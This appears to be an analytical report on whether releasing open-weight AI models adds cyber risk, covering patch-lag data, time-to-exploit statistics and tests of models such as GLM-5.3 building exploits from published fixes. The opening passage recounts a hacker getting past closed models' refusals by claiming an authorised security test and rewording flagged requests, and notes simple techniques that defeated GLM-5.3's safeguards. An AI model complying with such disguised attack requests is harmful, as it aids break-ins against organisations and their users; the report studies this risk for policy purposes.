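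The two rows for closed models differ because refusals are hard to get right in this field. A request to analyse a security fix looks the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. Uren describes a low-skilled hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, after telling them that the work was an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time the hacker reworded the request and continued. An open model without refusals adds little risk when closed models' refusals are this easy to get around.

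Newer closed models may set a tougher baseline. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in that result. The result also covers only simple techniques, and the hacker in Uren's account was patient rather than sophisticated.

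Existing open models can also be more capable than they appear. According to Lawfare, "Finding Zero-Days With Any Model", a post by former Google engineer Niels Provos, describes using older commercial and open-weight models inside software that directs them through a long task. A reviewer who tests old models without such software will underestimate what people could already do, and so overestimate what a new release adds.

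The right comparison depends on the decision. A developer choosing whether to publish one model should use the last row, because the models already public will stay public whatever it does. If it would otherwise offer the same model through a service, it should add that service to the last row and rate the service's refusals by how well they work in practice. A legislator considering a rule for all future releases needs forecasts of the world with and without the rule. The comparison with no AI is of little use for either decision, but a hospital can use it to judge how much more protection it needs than it used to.

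### When many small steps add up

The last row is the right baseline for a single release, but it is also where the marginal-risk argument is weakest. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any review finding a problem.

If a regulator blocks only models that would raise the risk of attack by more than 10% over the current level, models that each raise it by 8% will all pass. From a starting level of 100, the risk would reach about 216 after ten releases (100 × 1.08¹⁰) and about 466 after twenty, even though no reviewer made a mistake.

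It's also hard to tell in advance whether a new model will be a small step or a large one. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, wrote that GLM-5.2 had looked as if it might be an incremental update to GLM-5.1, but concluded that it had crossed a threshold he had been watching for.

An obvious fix is to measure every release against a fixed date as well as against the previous model. With a limit of 25% above the starting level, the first two models in the example would pass, at 108 and about 117, and the third would fail at about 126. NTIA seems to have recognized the need for something like this. It warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another that is equally unsafe, though its third condition still measured each release against earlier ones.

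Supporters of open release make the strong counterargument that withholding one model does not lower a baseline that others have set. After ten releases, the developer of the eleventh model can leave the level at 216 or raise it to 233, but cannot return it to 100. If a competitor publishes an equivalent model a month later, the developer has only kept the level lower for that month, and its own users have gone without the model.

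The reply is correct for one developer acting alone, but it doesn't refute the case for a rule that binds all developers. If the fixed limit had applied to all ten from the start, the level would have stopped at about 117. Without it, the ten together would have doubled the risk, even though each could truthfully say that its own model made little difference. Such a rule is achievable only if foreign developers accept it.

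The marginal-risk argument does not help a developer that releases the most capable open model, because no comparable open model yet exists to serve as the baseline. If CAISI's ranking is right, Z.ai could not have pointed to an equally capable open-weight model when it released GLM-5.3. It could have pointed only to closed models or to what rivals were likely to publish soon.

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, is neutral on the question and expects open weights to prove unsustainable eventually. He would rather let that become clear over time than use political capital on a ban now. The drawback of waiting is that if developers publish five models a year and the harm from each takes a year to show, five more are public by the time anyone can judge the first. In the example, those five would raise the level by a further 47%.

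The example so far assumes that releases help only attackers, which the letter's signatories deny. Suppose each release also helps defenders enough to cut the risk by 5%. The net increase per release is then about 2.6%, and ten releases raise the level to 129 instead of 216. If defenders gained slightly more than attackers, the level would fall with each release, and the cumulative objection would become an argument for publishing faster. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* accordingly calls for less effort on denying models to attackers and more on helping defenders adopt them. For attacks built from published fixes, defenders' gain depends heavily on whether machines are patched in time.

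## How long fixes take to reach the machines that need them

Patch lag starts only once a fix exists. Before that comes a separate delay, while the vendor writes and releases the fix.

### From report to fix

The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports flaws to vendors, gives them 120 days to fix each one and publishes the dates. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,417 of its advisories in *SoK*. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Those medians all fall just inside the deadline, so many vendors probably plan around it. The median for the most recent quarter was longer, at 148 days, but the data for that quarter cover only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws.

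Google fixes its Chrome browser faster. For flaws reported by outsiders, the median time to fix was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and between 36 and 45 days in 2026. Flaws took 16 to 26 days to fix when the report named an AI system as the finder. The reason isn't clear, but those flaws may have been more serious, or the reports may have come with better evidence.

Open-source projects vary more. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim et al., 2026) cites a median of 11 days from report to fix in one study of 269 JavaScript packages, and about two months in another study of 686 Python packages. In the Python study, maintainers fixed 41% of the flaws only after the details were public, whereas coordinated disclosure is meant to have the fix ready first.

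All these medians cover only flaws that someone fixed, so they leave out reports that nobody acted on, including many that AI tools have sent to maintainers in bulk.

A quick fix doesn't always reach users quickly, either. Sridharkumar and colleagues examined 94 flaws that took at least a year to get from their first trace on GitHub to an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The median time to a patch was 9 days, but the median time to public disclosure was 619 days. The researchers chose these flaws for their delays, so they are extreme rather than typical examples of the patch gap in the Copy Fail case.

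### The OpenSSL flaw of 2002

On 30 July 2002 the developers of OpenSSL, a free library that web servers use to encrypt connections, announced a flaw that let an attacker take over the server. Rescorla had advance warning and was ready to track how administrators responded. *Security holes... Who cares?* (Rescorla, 2003) followed 891 servers found through Google searches, testing each one twice a day with a harmless message that fixed and unfixed servers answered differently.

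Administrators fixed 16% of the OpenSSL servers in the first day and had fixed less than a third after two weeks. After 27 days, 60% were still vulnerable and hardly anyone was still updating. There was good reason to expect a faster response, because OpenSSL is security software, its users were mostly experienced Unix administrators, and every major open-source supplier had an update ready within two days.

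In mid-September a worm called Slapper began to spread through the flaw. Administrators responded with another round of updates, which again started quickly, and the share of servers still vulnerable was falling toward a floor of about a third. Rescorla concluded that roughly a third of administrators update when they hear of a flaw, another third update when attacks start, and the rest never update. He cautions against drawing firm conclusions from this single event.

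How quickly a server was fixed depended heavily on who ran it. After 27 days, 71% of servers were still vulnerable among operators with fewer than five in the sample, compared with 15% at Verio, the largest hosting company. Two of the sudden drops in the curve came from hosting companies that updated all their customers' servers at about the same time. Another company, Alabanza, did nothing until the worm appeared and then fixed everything.

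### A formula for the curve

Patching usually follows this shape, with a fast early drop and then a long tail. A simple formula describes it:

**u(t) = r + (1 − r) · 2^(−t/h)**

Here u is the share of machines still unpatched t days after the fix comes out, and r is the share that nobody ever patches. The half-life, h, is the time owners take to patch half of the remaining machines that they will eventually patch.

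Suppose r is 10% and h is 30 days. Then 75% of machines are still exposed 14 days after the fix comes out, 16% after 120 days and 11% after 210. If the vendor took 110 days to fix a flaw reported on 1 January, the fix would come out on 21 April, and 16% of machines would still be exposed on 19 August.

Rescorla fitted a curve of the same form to the OpenSSL data, with r at about 60% and h at about six days. Most administrators did not act, but those who did acted promptly. After the worm appeared, r fell to about a third, so r is closer to the share of machines that won't be patched without another scare than to the share that will never be patched.

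Some machines will never get a fix. Markatos, Smaragdakis and colleagues looked at 44.3 million internet-connected devices and found that more than 6 million ran at least one popular program in a version its maker no longer supports.

Rescorla argued that vendors who release a fix but hold back the details of the flaw gain nothing by waiting more than a month to publish them, because nearly everyone who is going to update has done so by then. The one-month limit depends on the six-day half-life. If the half-life were 30 days, the same reasoning would support a wait of almost five months.

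With the illustrative values, the average machine is exposed for about 75 days in the first year, and the 10% of machines that are never patched account for nearly half of that total. Halving the half-life to 15 days would cut the total by 26%, and halving r to 5% would cut it by 21%. Over two years, halving r has the larger effect, cutting the total by 31% compared with 17% for halving the half-life. Faster updates help more against attacks that come soon after a fix, but they don't protect machines that are never patched, which an attacker can still break into years later.

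### Organisations in 2025

The most widely quoted current figures come from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* and cover only flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue. Organisations fully remediated 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to full resolution rose from 32 days to 43. According to CyberScoop, the sample included more than 13,000 organisations.

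This measure is demanding because a single missed server means a flaw doesn't count as fully fixed. Organisations fully fixed only about a quarter of the flaws, so the 43-day median presumably covers only those. A median that included the rest would be longer.

The security firm Qualys, which supplied some of the data, published a more detailed analysis, *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026). It uses 1.01 billion records from more than 10,000 organisations, covering November 2021 to October 2025. Each record is one KEV flaw on one machine. The analysts counted how many records were still open at set intervals after CISA added the flaw to the catalogue, including those that nobody ever closed. Here are their results for the last two years beside the formula, with r at 10% and two half-lives.

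| Days | Qualys, year to October 2024 | Qualys, year to October 2025 | Formula, h = 30 | Formula, h = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60% | 68% | 87% | 75% |
| 28 | 27% | 35% | 57% | 35% |
| 91 | 15% | 21% | 21% | 11% |
| 182 | 9% | 13% | 11% | 10% |
| 364 | 5% | 9% | 10% | 10% |

Neither half-life fits the 2025 data throughout. A 30-day half-life greatly overestimates how many machines are unpatched in the first month, but it is close from the third month onwards. A 15-day half-life is right at day 28 but gives about half the true figure at day 91.

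One reason is that organisations had already closed about 14% of the records by the day of listing. Another is that no single half-life describes a mixture of laptops that update overnight and network equipment that someone has to take out of service. For a flaw in IOS XE, the system that runs many Cisco routers and switches, the median time to close was 232 days. Qualys chose this flaw and 51 others because it had complete records of when attacks on them began, so the flaw may not be typical, but it shows how far one product's time to close can be from the average.

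The 2025 column also shows how much an attacker would have gained by being ready sooner. An attacker ready 28 days after listing would have found 35% of the flaws still open. One ready after 7 days would have found 68%, nearly twice as many. Being ready another week earlier, on the day of listing, would have raised the figure only to 86%. An attacker who took a year would still have found 9% open, or about 47 million records.

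Qualys also reports a median of 9 days from detecting a flaw to closing it. This is shorter than Verizon's 43 days because it covers individual machines that received a fix, not the time an organisation takes to fix every affected machine. A company can patch half its laptops in 9 days and still need 43 to reach the last one. The longer figure is more relevant for an attacker who needs only one way in.

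That 9-day median was the same in 2024 and 2025, even though the curve got worse. The number of records rose from 296 million in 2024 to 527 million in 2025, and Qualys concludes that teams worked as fast as before but were overwhelmed by the volume. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026), who heads threat research at Qualys, repeats the Verizon report's suggestion that the data may reveal a "speed of light" for patching, a maximum pace that depends on human review, approvals and scheduled downtime.

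The best evidence for such a limit comes from the first week after detection. In each of the four years, between 58% and 63% of records were still open after seven days. The limit looks less rigid over a month, since the share open at day 28 fell from 35% in 2023 to 27% in 2024 before it rose again. The worse results in 2025 could also reflect a change in the mix of flaws, because the catalogue gains different ones every year and those added in 2025 may affect products that are harder to update. Qualys sells automated patching, so it has an interest in the idea that people have reached their limit.

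### What shortens the lag

Automatic updates help because they don't wait for the owner to decide. In *The Attack of the Clones* (2015), Nappa, Johnson and colleagues studied 1,593 flaws in ten Windows programs, including Chrome, Firefox, Adobe Reader and Word, using data from 8.4 million computers running Symantec's security products. Programs that updated themselves had significantly shorter median times to patch. Lbath and colleagues put the time to patch half of the vulnerable computers at 27 days with silent updates, which install without asking, and 41 days with manual ones. If 10% of computers never update, those figures correspond to half-lives of about 23 and 35 days, so the illustrative half-life of 30 days lies between them.

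Even 27 days is slow for an update that installs without the user's permission. But the flaws date from 2008 to 2012, when several of the programs were only just introducing automatic updates (Firefox got them in August 2012). Today's silent updates may well be faster. In that period, the median share of vulnerable computers that had the fix when an exploit came out was at most 14%, which left attackers plenty of targets.

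Nappa and colleagues also found that a computer could hold several copies of the same flaw. A user might have an up-to-date Flash plug-in in the browser but an old Flash library inside Adobe Reader. The researchers demonstrated attacks through such forgotten copies. For 80 flaws in code that two programs shared, the two fixes came out a median of 11 days apart, and at most 118. A patched computer could also become vulnerable again, for example when a printer driver installed an old version of Adobe Reader for reading the manual. The formula cannot represent such reversals, because its unpatched share can only fall.

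Many companies turn off automatic updates because an update can break other software that depends on the program. Dumitraș (2015), a co-author of the study, described a conflict between avoiding such breakage and closing the window for attackers quickly. The OpenSSL developers faced this conflict in 2002. Their first fix contained a new fault that let attackers crash a server, the next version had trouble compiling, and only the third was sound. At the end of Rescorla's study, 14% of the servers were still running the faulty first version and 19% had the sound one.

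Updating software components carries a modest risk of breakage. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, projects accepted 65% of automated security updates to the components they relied on, and 3% of the updates stopped the software from building. Caution causes longer delays when a whole company has to patch. They also cite research showing that a patch for desktop software in enterprises can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines. The illustrative curve is close to that, with 89% patched after 180 days.

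One competent operator looking after many machines may achieve as much as automation. The Verio servers in 2002 belonged to many customers, none of whom needed to know about OpenSSL.

### Servers that run open models

Many people run open-weight models with Ollama, a free program for a personal computer or a rented server. It has no built-in login, so anyone who finds a server open to the internet can use it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet for such servers every day for a year from February 2025 and recorded which version of Ollama each one was running. They found 152,137 addresses in total, with about 13,000 active on an average day.

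For each of five known flaws in Ollama, the researchers listed the addresses running a version older than the fix and checked them again at the end of the year. Depending on the flaw, only 0.43% to 2.90% had upgraded, and 30% to 65% had disappeared. Another 882 to 1,796 addresses had appeared running versions already out of date.

In the two months after the fix for a flaw that let outsiders get round access controls, the share of servers with an outdated version fell from 61% to 41%. The share fell mostly because old servers went offline and new ones started with newer software. Hardly any of the decline came from owners installing the fix. Someone who saw only the overall shares would miss this, because the decline looks like the patching curve that earlier researchers reported for Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL.

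The upgrade figures are probably somewhat too low. If an owner replaces an old server with an updated one at a new address, the scan records a disappearance and an arrival instead of an upgrade. But even among the addresses that stayed, at most about 8% were upgraded. The scan also covered only servers open to the whole internet, whose owners are presumably less careful than other Ollama users.

Turnover does not reliably remove old software, either. The most common version over the year, 0.1.33, was released in 2024 and has a flaw that lets an attacker run code on the server. The share of servers with that flaw rose from 7.9% to 9.3%, even though a fix was available before the study began. A developer who published a safer version of an open model would depend on people like these servers' operators to install it.

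### Machines and flaws outside the data

Each of these studies covers only the machines its authors could see. Rescorla's search could find only websites that Google listed. Qualys has records for machines that its customers scan, and those customers pay for help finding flaws, so they probably patch sooner than a small clinic with no security staff. The Verizon figures have a similar weakness. *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (scaveza, 2026) reports that Tenable, another seller of vulnerability software, also contributed remediation data to them. Patch lag across all organisations is therefore likely to be longer than these studies report.

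Counting unpatched machines can also exaggerate the danger, because a firewall may block the attack or an administrator may have switched off the feature that contains the flaw. Qualys, which also sells tests that account for such protections, reports that they confirm a risk from only a fraction of the flaws it rates as highly exploitable. Workarounds help only if people know about them. In 2002 administrators could have stopped the OpenSSL attack by turning off an obsolete protocol with one line in a settings file, but no more than 10 of the 891 servers appeared to have done so.

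The Qualys curve begins when CISA lists the flaw, which is not always when the fix comes out. If the fix was already available, the true lag is longer than the curve shows. If attacks began before there was a fix, the curve includes days when owners had nothing to install.

A bigger gap in the data is that neither Verizon nor Qualys provides a curve for flaws outside the KEV catalogue. Owners probably patch these more slowly, because a listing tells them that attackers are already using a flaw, and they presumably deal with listed flaws first. A model that can turn almost any published fix into an attack would also threaten machines that have unlisted flaws.

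## Whether attackers now exploit flaws sooner

Slow patching does more harm if attackers are getting faster, and the most widely quoted figures suggest that they are. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, averages the time from a fix to the first observed attack. That average fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023, according to Lbath and colleagues. For 2024 it was −1, or a day before the fix. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates −7 days for 2025 and concludes that attackers now routinely strike before a patch is out.

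Lbath and colleagues found no such acceleration in CISA's KEV catalogue. They counted the days from the publication of a flaw's CVE record, the numbered public entry that identifies it, to its listing in the catalogue. The median was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. CISA listed 24% to 30% of each year's flaws on or before the day their CVE records were published, with no trend. Public exploit code, which attackers can copy, typically followed the record by a day or two between 2020 and 2025, but the median delay rose to 5 days in 2026.

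The security company VulnCheck keeps a larger list of attacked flaws than CISA does, and added 884 in 2025 to CISA's 245. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reported that attackers had used 28.96% of the 884 on or before the day of the CVE record, up from 23.6% the year before. *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) presented this as acceleration, but Garrity described the timing as "highly consistent" with 2024. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reported that the share fell back to 23.43% in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the median time from record to first known attack fell from 120 days to 80, which Garrity took as a sign that attackers were getting faster overall.

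All these figures can be correct, because they measure different things.

### Ten flaws measured in four ways

Suppose attackers first use seven of ten flaws 3 days after the fix and the other three 60 days before it. The median time to exploit is +3 days, but the mean is (7 × 3 − 3 × 60) / 10, or about −16 days. An analyst could truthfully report that attackers beat the fix by about 16 days on average, even though they first used most of the flaws after it.

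To compare this with the CISA data, suppose also that each CVE record comes out on the day of the fix, and that CISA lists the three early cases that day and the other seven two days after the first attack. The last two columns of the table show what happens if attackers change their behaviour.

| Measure | Original example | Seven flaws attacked after 1 day, not 3 | Three flaws attacked 120 days early, not 60 |
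|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, fix to first attack | −15.9 days | −17.3 days | −33.9 days |
| Median, fix to first attack | 3 days | 1 day | 3 days |
| Median, record to CISA listing | 5 days | 3 days | 5 days |
| Listed on or before the day of the record | 30% | 30% | 30% |

If AI helps people turn published fixes into attacks, the figures should change as they do in the third column, where the mean hardly moves and both medians fall by two days. In the fourth column, the mean more than doubles and nothing else changes. Mandiant's falling average is therefore mostly evidence about zero-days. Lbath and colleagues' steady median is better evidence about attacks on published fixes, but it can't show whether secret attacks are starting earlier.

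The result also depends on the start date. If the ten CVE records had been published four days after the fixes, all ten flaws would count as attacked before publication. Garrity acknowledged to Infosecurity Magazine that the record's date is an imperfect starting point, since some flaws had already appeared in public advisories. CISA listed the Copy Fail flaw in Linux within days of its disclosure, but at least four weeks after the fix entered public code.

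The end date is no more reliable. CISA lists a flaw once it has reliable evidence of an attack, which may be long after the attack began. CISA also misses many exploited flaws. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against vulnerable machines it runs as decoys, and CISA had listed only 12 of them.

### What moves Mandiant's average

A few very early attacks can lower a mean considerably. Among the 52 well-documented flaws that Qualys examined, attackers had used 26 before disclosure, including a Windows kernel flaw that they used 182 days early. Google's average for 2024 came from 112 flaws. In a sample of that size, replacing four flaws attacked on the day of the fix with four attacked 182 days early would lower the mean by 6.5 days, which is more than the entire fall from −1 to −7.

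Very late attacks raise the average, but Mandiant's 5-day average for 2023 excludes 15 flaws with unusually long delays, according to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*. With them included, the average is 47 days. A fall from 63 days to 47 would have attracted much less attention than a fall to 5, although the earlier averages may have left out extreme cases too.

It is also unclear whether Mandiant averaged the same kinds of flaw each year. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, a post by matthewnichols (2024) on Google's security forum, reports that attackers used 97 of the 138 flaws in the 2023 sample before a patch was available (zero-days) and 41 afterwards. CPO Magazine reported that attackers used 12% of the 41 within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, and that only two took more than six months. The average across all 138 could be at most about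 34 days, with each zero-day counted as zero. That limit assumes that each of the 41 took as long as these figures allow, and that the two slowest took from January 2023 until the analysis came out in October 2024.

The 47-day figure cannot cover the whole sample, and probably covers only the 41 flaws attacked after a patch. The 2024 average is negative, so it must include attacks that came before a patch. If the press reports are accurate, part of the drop from 5 days in 2023 to −1 in 2024 may come from a change in which flaws Mandiant counted.

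Zero-days made up 70% of the 2023 sample, up from 61% or 62% in earlier years, according to CPO Magazine. Attackers may have come to prefer them, but Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* also mentions better detection as a possible cause. Spotting more secret attacks would lower the average even if attackers changed nothing.

### Attacks that come to light late

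Attackers were exploiting flaws months ahead of a fix well before AI could help them. In a 2012 study that Lbath and colleagues cite, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș found that zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure. That average covers only flaws that attackers used before disclosure, so comparing it with Mandiant's −7 doesn't show that attackers have slowed down.

The 312-day figure also means that recent data are provisional. If an attack began in December 2025 and stayed secret for that long, nobody would have known about it until October 2026. Slow attacks are missing too, since a flaw published in 2025 and first attacked in 2027 can't yet appear in the data. Their absence makes attackers seem to exploit recent flaws sooner than they exploited older ones.

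To account for the missing slow attacks, Lbath and colleagues counted only flaws that CISA added to its catalogue within 90 days of the CVE record, and left out records less than 104 days old. Flaws from every year therefore had the same 90 days to be listed, but the median excludes any that took longer.

That choice may explain why another analysis of the same catalogue reached the opposite conclusion. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) found that the median time from publication to CISA listing fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5 days in 2025, and concluded that the window for predicting attacks had collapsed. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* adds that the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5. A mean so far above the median implies that some flaws were listed very late. If the flaws from 2025 had less time to be listed than those from 2024, both the median and the mean would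 have fallen even if attackers were no faster.

Rapid7 also found that the number of newly published severe flaws attackers had used rose from 71 to 146. This is an increase in number rather than speed, and may be more worrying, but VulnCheck's larger list shows no comparable jump in early attacks.

### Why VulnCheck's median fell

The detailed counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) show what produced the drop from 120 days to 80. The counts cover flaws of any age that attackers were first seen using in each period.

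| First known attack, counted from the CVE record | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same day or earlier | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days later | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days later | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year later | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

The share attacked within the first 31 days was almost the same in both periods, at 38% and 39%. The median fell mainly because flaws more than a year old made up less of the list, which doesn't mean that attackers reached new flaws sooner. The smaller share of old flaws could result from the rise in published flaws, since new ones now make up more of what there is to attack.

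Within the first month, attacks shifted from on or before the day the CVE record was published to the weeks after it. Some of this shift may come from how companies issue records. When a company issues a record because it has seen an attack, the attack precedes the record, however long the flaw has been public. VulnCheck itself published the records for 81 of the 884 flaws in 2025 (9%) and 34 of the 495 in the first half of 2026 (7%).

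### More published flaws, but not faster attacks

The number of published flaws has changed far more than the speed of attacks. Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 CVE records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The monthly total rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, Microsoft, and the Linux kernel and Chrome projects accounted for two thirds of the annual increase. The share of flaws rated critical or high rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026.

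AI probably contributed a good deal to this, though the records can't show how much. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the 2026 records credit an AI system with finding the flaw, and most name no tool at all. Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software grew 2.8-fold, compared with 1.6-fold for those from outside researchers and bug bounty programmes. Lbath and colleagues infer that code owners have gained most so far from using AI to find flaws.

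Attackers use very few of the flaws that researchers publish. By the end of 2025, they had used about 1% of those published that year, according to VulnCheck (2026). The ratio of newly attacked flaws of any age to newly published ones fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used a similar share of AI-found flaws, 14 of the 1,061 that Garrity could trace, or 1.3%.

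Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for why attack times have not changed. Defenders may have handled more findings, and more severe ones, without slowing down. Or attackers may not yet be using AI at scale, or in ways that the catalogues record. They say they cannot tell from the records which explanation is correct.

The first explanation fits the data on vendors better than the data on owners. Vendors' median time to fix has held steady, but Verizon and Qualys both found that organisations left more known-exploited flaws open in 2025 than in 2024. The second explanation has some direct support. Kutscher, drawing on more than 500,000 hours of investigations, did not consider 2025 the year when breaches "were the direct result of AI", and attributed the vast majority to ordinary human and systemic failures.

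VulnCheck's counts suggest another possibility, that attackers were never short of flaws. They used roughly 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days, in line with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025, although far more were available. A criminal group that already ignores 99% of flaws gains little from having more of them. Its limit may be the work of building a reliable attack, or of making money from the machines it breaks into. If the limit is building attacks, a model that does that work could quickly raise these counts.

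None of these data cover flaws published after the most capable open-weight models appeared. VulnCheck's figures stop at the end of June 2026, and Lbath and colleagues' attack times include no flaw published after mid-July. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August. A steady trend up to July is reassuring about earlier models, but it is little guide to what happens once anyone can download a model that builds attacks from fixes.

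Time to exploit could also fail to show the change when it comes, because it covers only flaws that someone attacks. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws in one year, each 5 days after the fix. The next year they exploit ten similar flaws just as quickly, plus ten harder ones that they couldn't exploit before, each 60 days after the fix. The average rises from 5 days to 32.5, so attackers appear to have slowed down even though they exploited twice as many flaws.

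### What faster patching can still prevent

A negative time to exploit means that patching alone is not enough. System owners can't install a fix before it exists, and installing it later does not remove an intruder who has already broken in. They also need other protections, such as keeping systems off the public internet, separating them so that one break-in does not expose everything, and watching for signs of intrusion. Vendors can also help by finding flaws before attackers do.

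Qualys goes further and argues that no amount of faster manual patching can close the gap, but one of its own examples suggests that faster patching would still help. Attackers had a working exploit for the file-compression program WinRAR 110 days before disclosure, and the average organisation then took another 137 days to deal with the flaw. Faster patching could not have shortened the first 110 days, but it could have removed much of the remaining 137, which made up more than half of the total exposure.

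More attackers often start exploiting a flaw after it is disclosed. At least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software before patches came out in July 2025, and three more used it afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The same happened with Log4j on a much larger scale. An owner who patched SharePoint the day the patches came out would still have been exposed to the first two groups, but not to any later group that had not already broken in.

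VulnCheck's table gives a rough idea of how much patching can achieve. In both periods, the first known attack came more than a month after the CVE record for about three in five of the attacked flaws. If a fix was available when the record came out, an owner who installed it within a month would have done so before any known attack on those flaws. Where the danger is greatest, CISA's latest directive calls for much faster patching, in as little as three days, depending on factors such as whether attackers are already using the flaw and whether they can automate the attack.

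Even perfect patching would not prevent most break-ins, since exploits began only 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025. Voice phishing accounted for another 11%, and access left over from an earlier compromise for 10%.

Decisions about open weights therefore depend partly on which ability a model has. Shorter patch lag directly protects against a model that turns published fixes into attacks. But a model that finds unknown flaws may help people attack before any fix exists, when shorter patch lag offers no protection. A single pre-release score for "cyber capability" would hide this difference.

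Time to exploit also measures only the first attack. A state agency might use a flaw a week before the fix, giving a time to exploit of −7 days. If a newly released model then let a thousand criminal groups use the same flaw within two days of the fix, the figure would still be −7.

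## What open-weight models have added to attack and defence so far

The records of real attacks stop before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, so the evidence on what open-weight models add comes from tests and a few incidents that investigators have described in detail. The tests leave little doubt that the best open models can turn published fixes into working attacks, but it is much less clear how many extra victims this has caused.

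### Six Firefox releases

Ament and colleagues, at the research group Epoch AI, tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit the patch gap in Firefox. Mozilla develops the browser in public, so anyone can read a security fix before it reaches Firefox's 200 million users. For each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, the researchers gave the model up to 48 hours and only the information available at the time of release. The model had to build a web page that would read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything.

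GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions, using about $1,000 of computing for each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. If a user receives a fix seven days after it appears in public code, an attacker who needs 48 hours has five days to use the flaw, and one who needs 12 hours has six and a half.

The published fixes were not always enough for a working attack. In one attempt the model used an upcoming fix to gain a foothold inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections kept it from reaching the file, so it had to add several more stages. All the attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Similar attacks should now be harder, and the same experiment on later versions might fail.

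The $1,000 also leaves out the preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the whole Firefox project, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment, which is at least $17,000 for each of the six versions. They meant to mimic an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but such a hacker would struggle to pay for the preparation or carry it out. A group that attacked every new release, or bought a finished set-up, would have much less trouble.

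The researchers spent about as much on Chrome and failed. They don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger model might have worked. Still, GLM-5.3 did not succeed against every browser whose fixes are public.

### The same work with closed models

The Firefox experiment did not test a human team or a closed model on the same task, so it shows an ability but does not measure marginal risk. The closest comparison is Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, from June 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, working alone, built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches and 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the Windows kernel, whose source code is not public. Anthropic's publicly available models could also build some exploits, though fewer, when the company turned off their safeguards.

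GLM-5.3's six out of six and Mythos Preview's 8 out of 18 aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counted successes per patch, while Ament and colleagues counted them per release. A release can contain many fixes, and an attacker needs to exploit only one. If a model has an independent 20% chance of exploiting each fix, it has an 89% chance of exploiting at least one in a release of ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A model's failure on most fixes therefore gives defenders little protection.

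In Anthropic's later direct comparison of the two models, Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 built end-to-end exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026). Chance could easily account for a difference of six. Anthropic sells closed models and gains commercially from alarm about free competitors, but it has less reason to exaggerate a finding that a free model had nearly caught up with its own.

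ExploitBench, a public benchmark, gives a longer series of scores. Each of its 41 tasks supplies a vulnerable version of the engine that runs web code in Chrome, together with the patch that fixes the flaw, and the model has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark is therefore close to a direct test of turning fixes into attacks. The first scores below come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and the Kimi K3 score from a joint test that UK AISI and CAISI published later in July. Z.ai reported the GLM-5.3 score itself.

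| Model | Who could use it | ExploitBench score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone, open weights from June 2026 | 21% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Anyone, open weights from late July | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Anyone, open weights from late August | 54% | Z.ai |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The public, through a service | 38% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | The public, through a service | 41% | CAISI |
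| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected defenders | 57% | CAISI |

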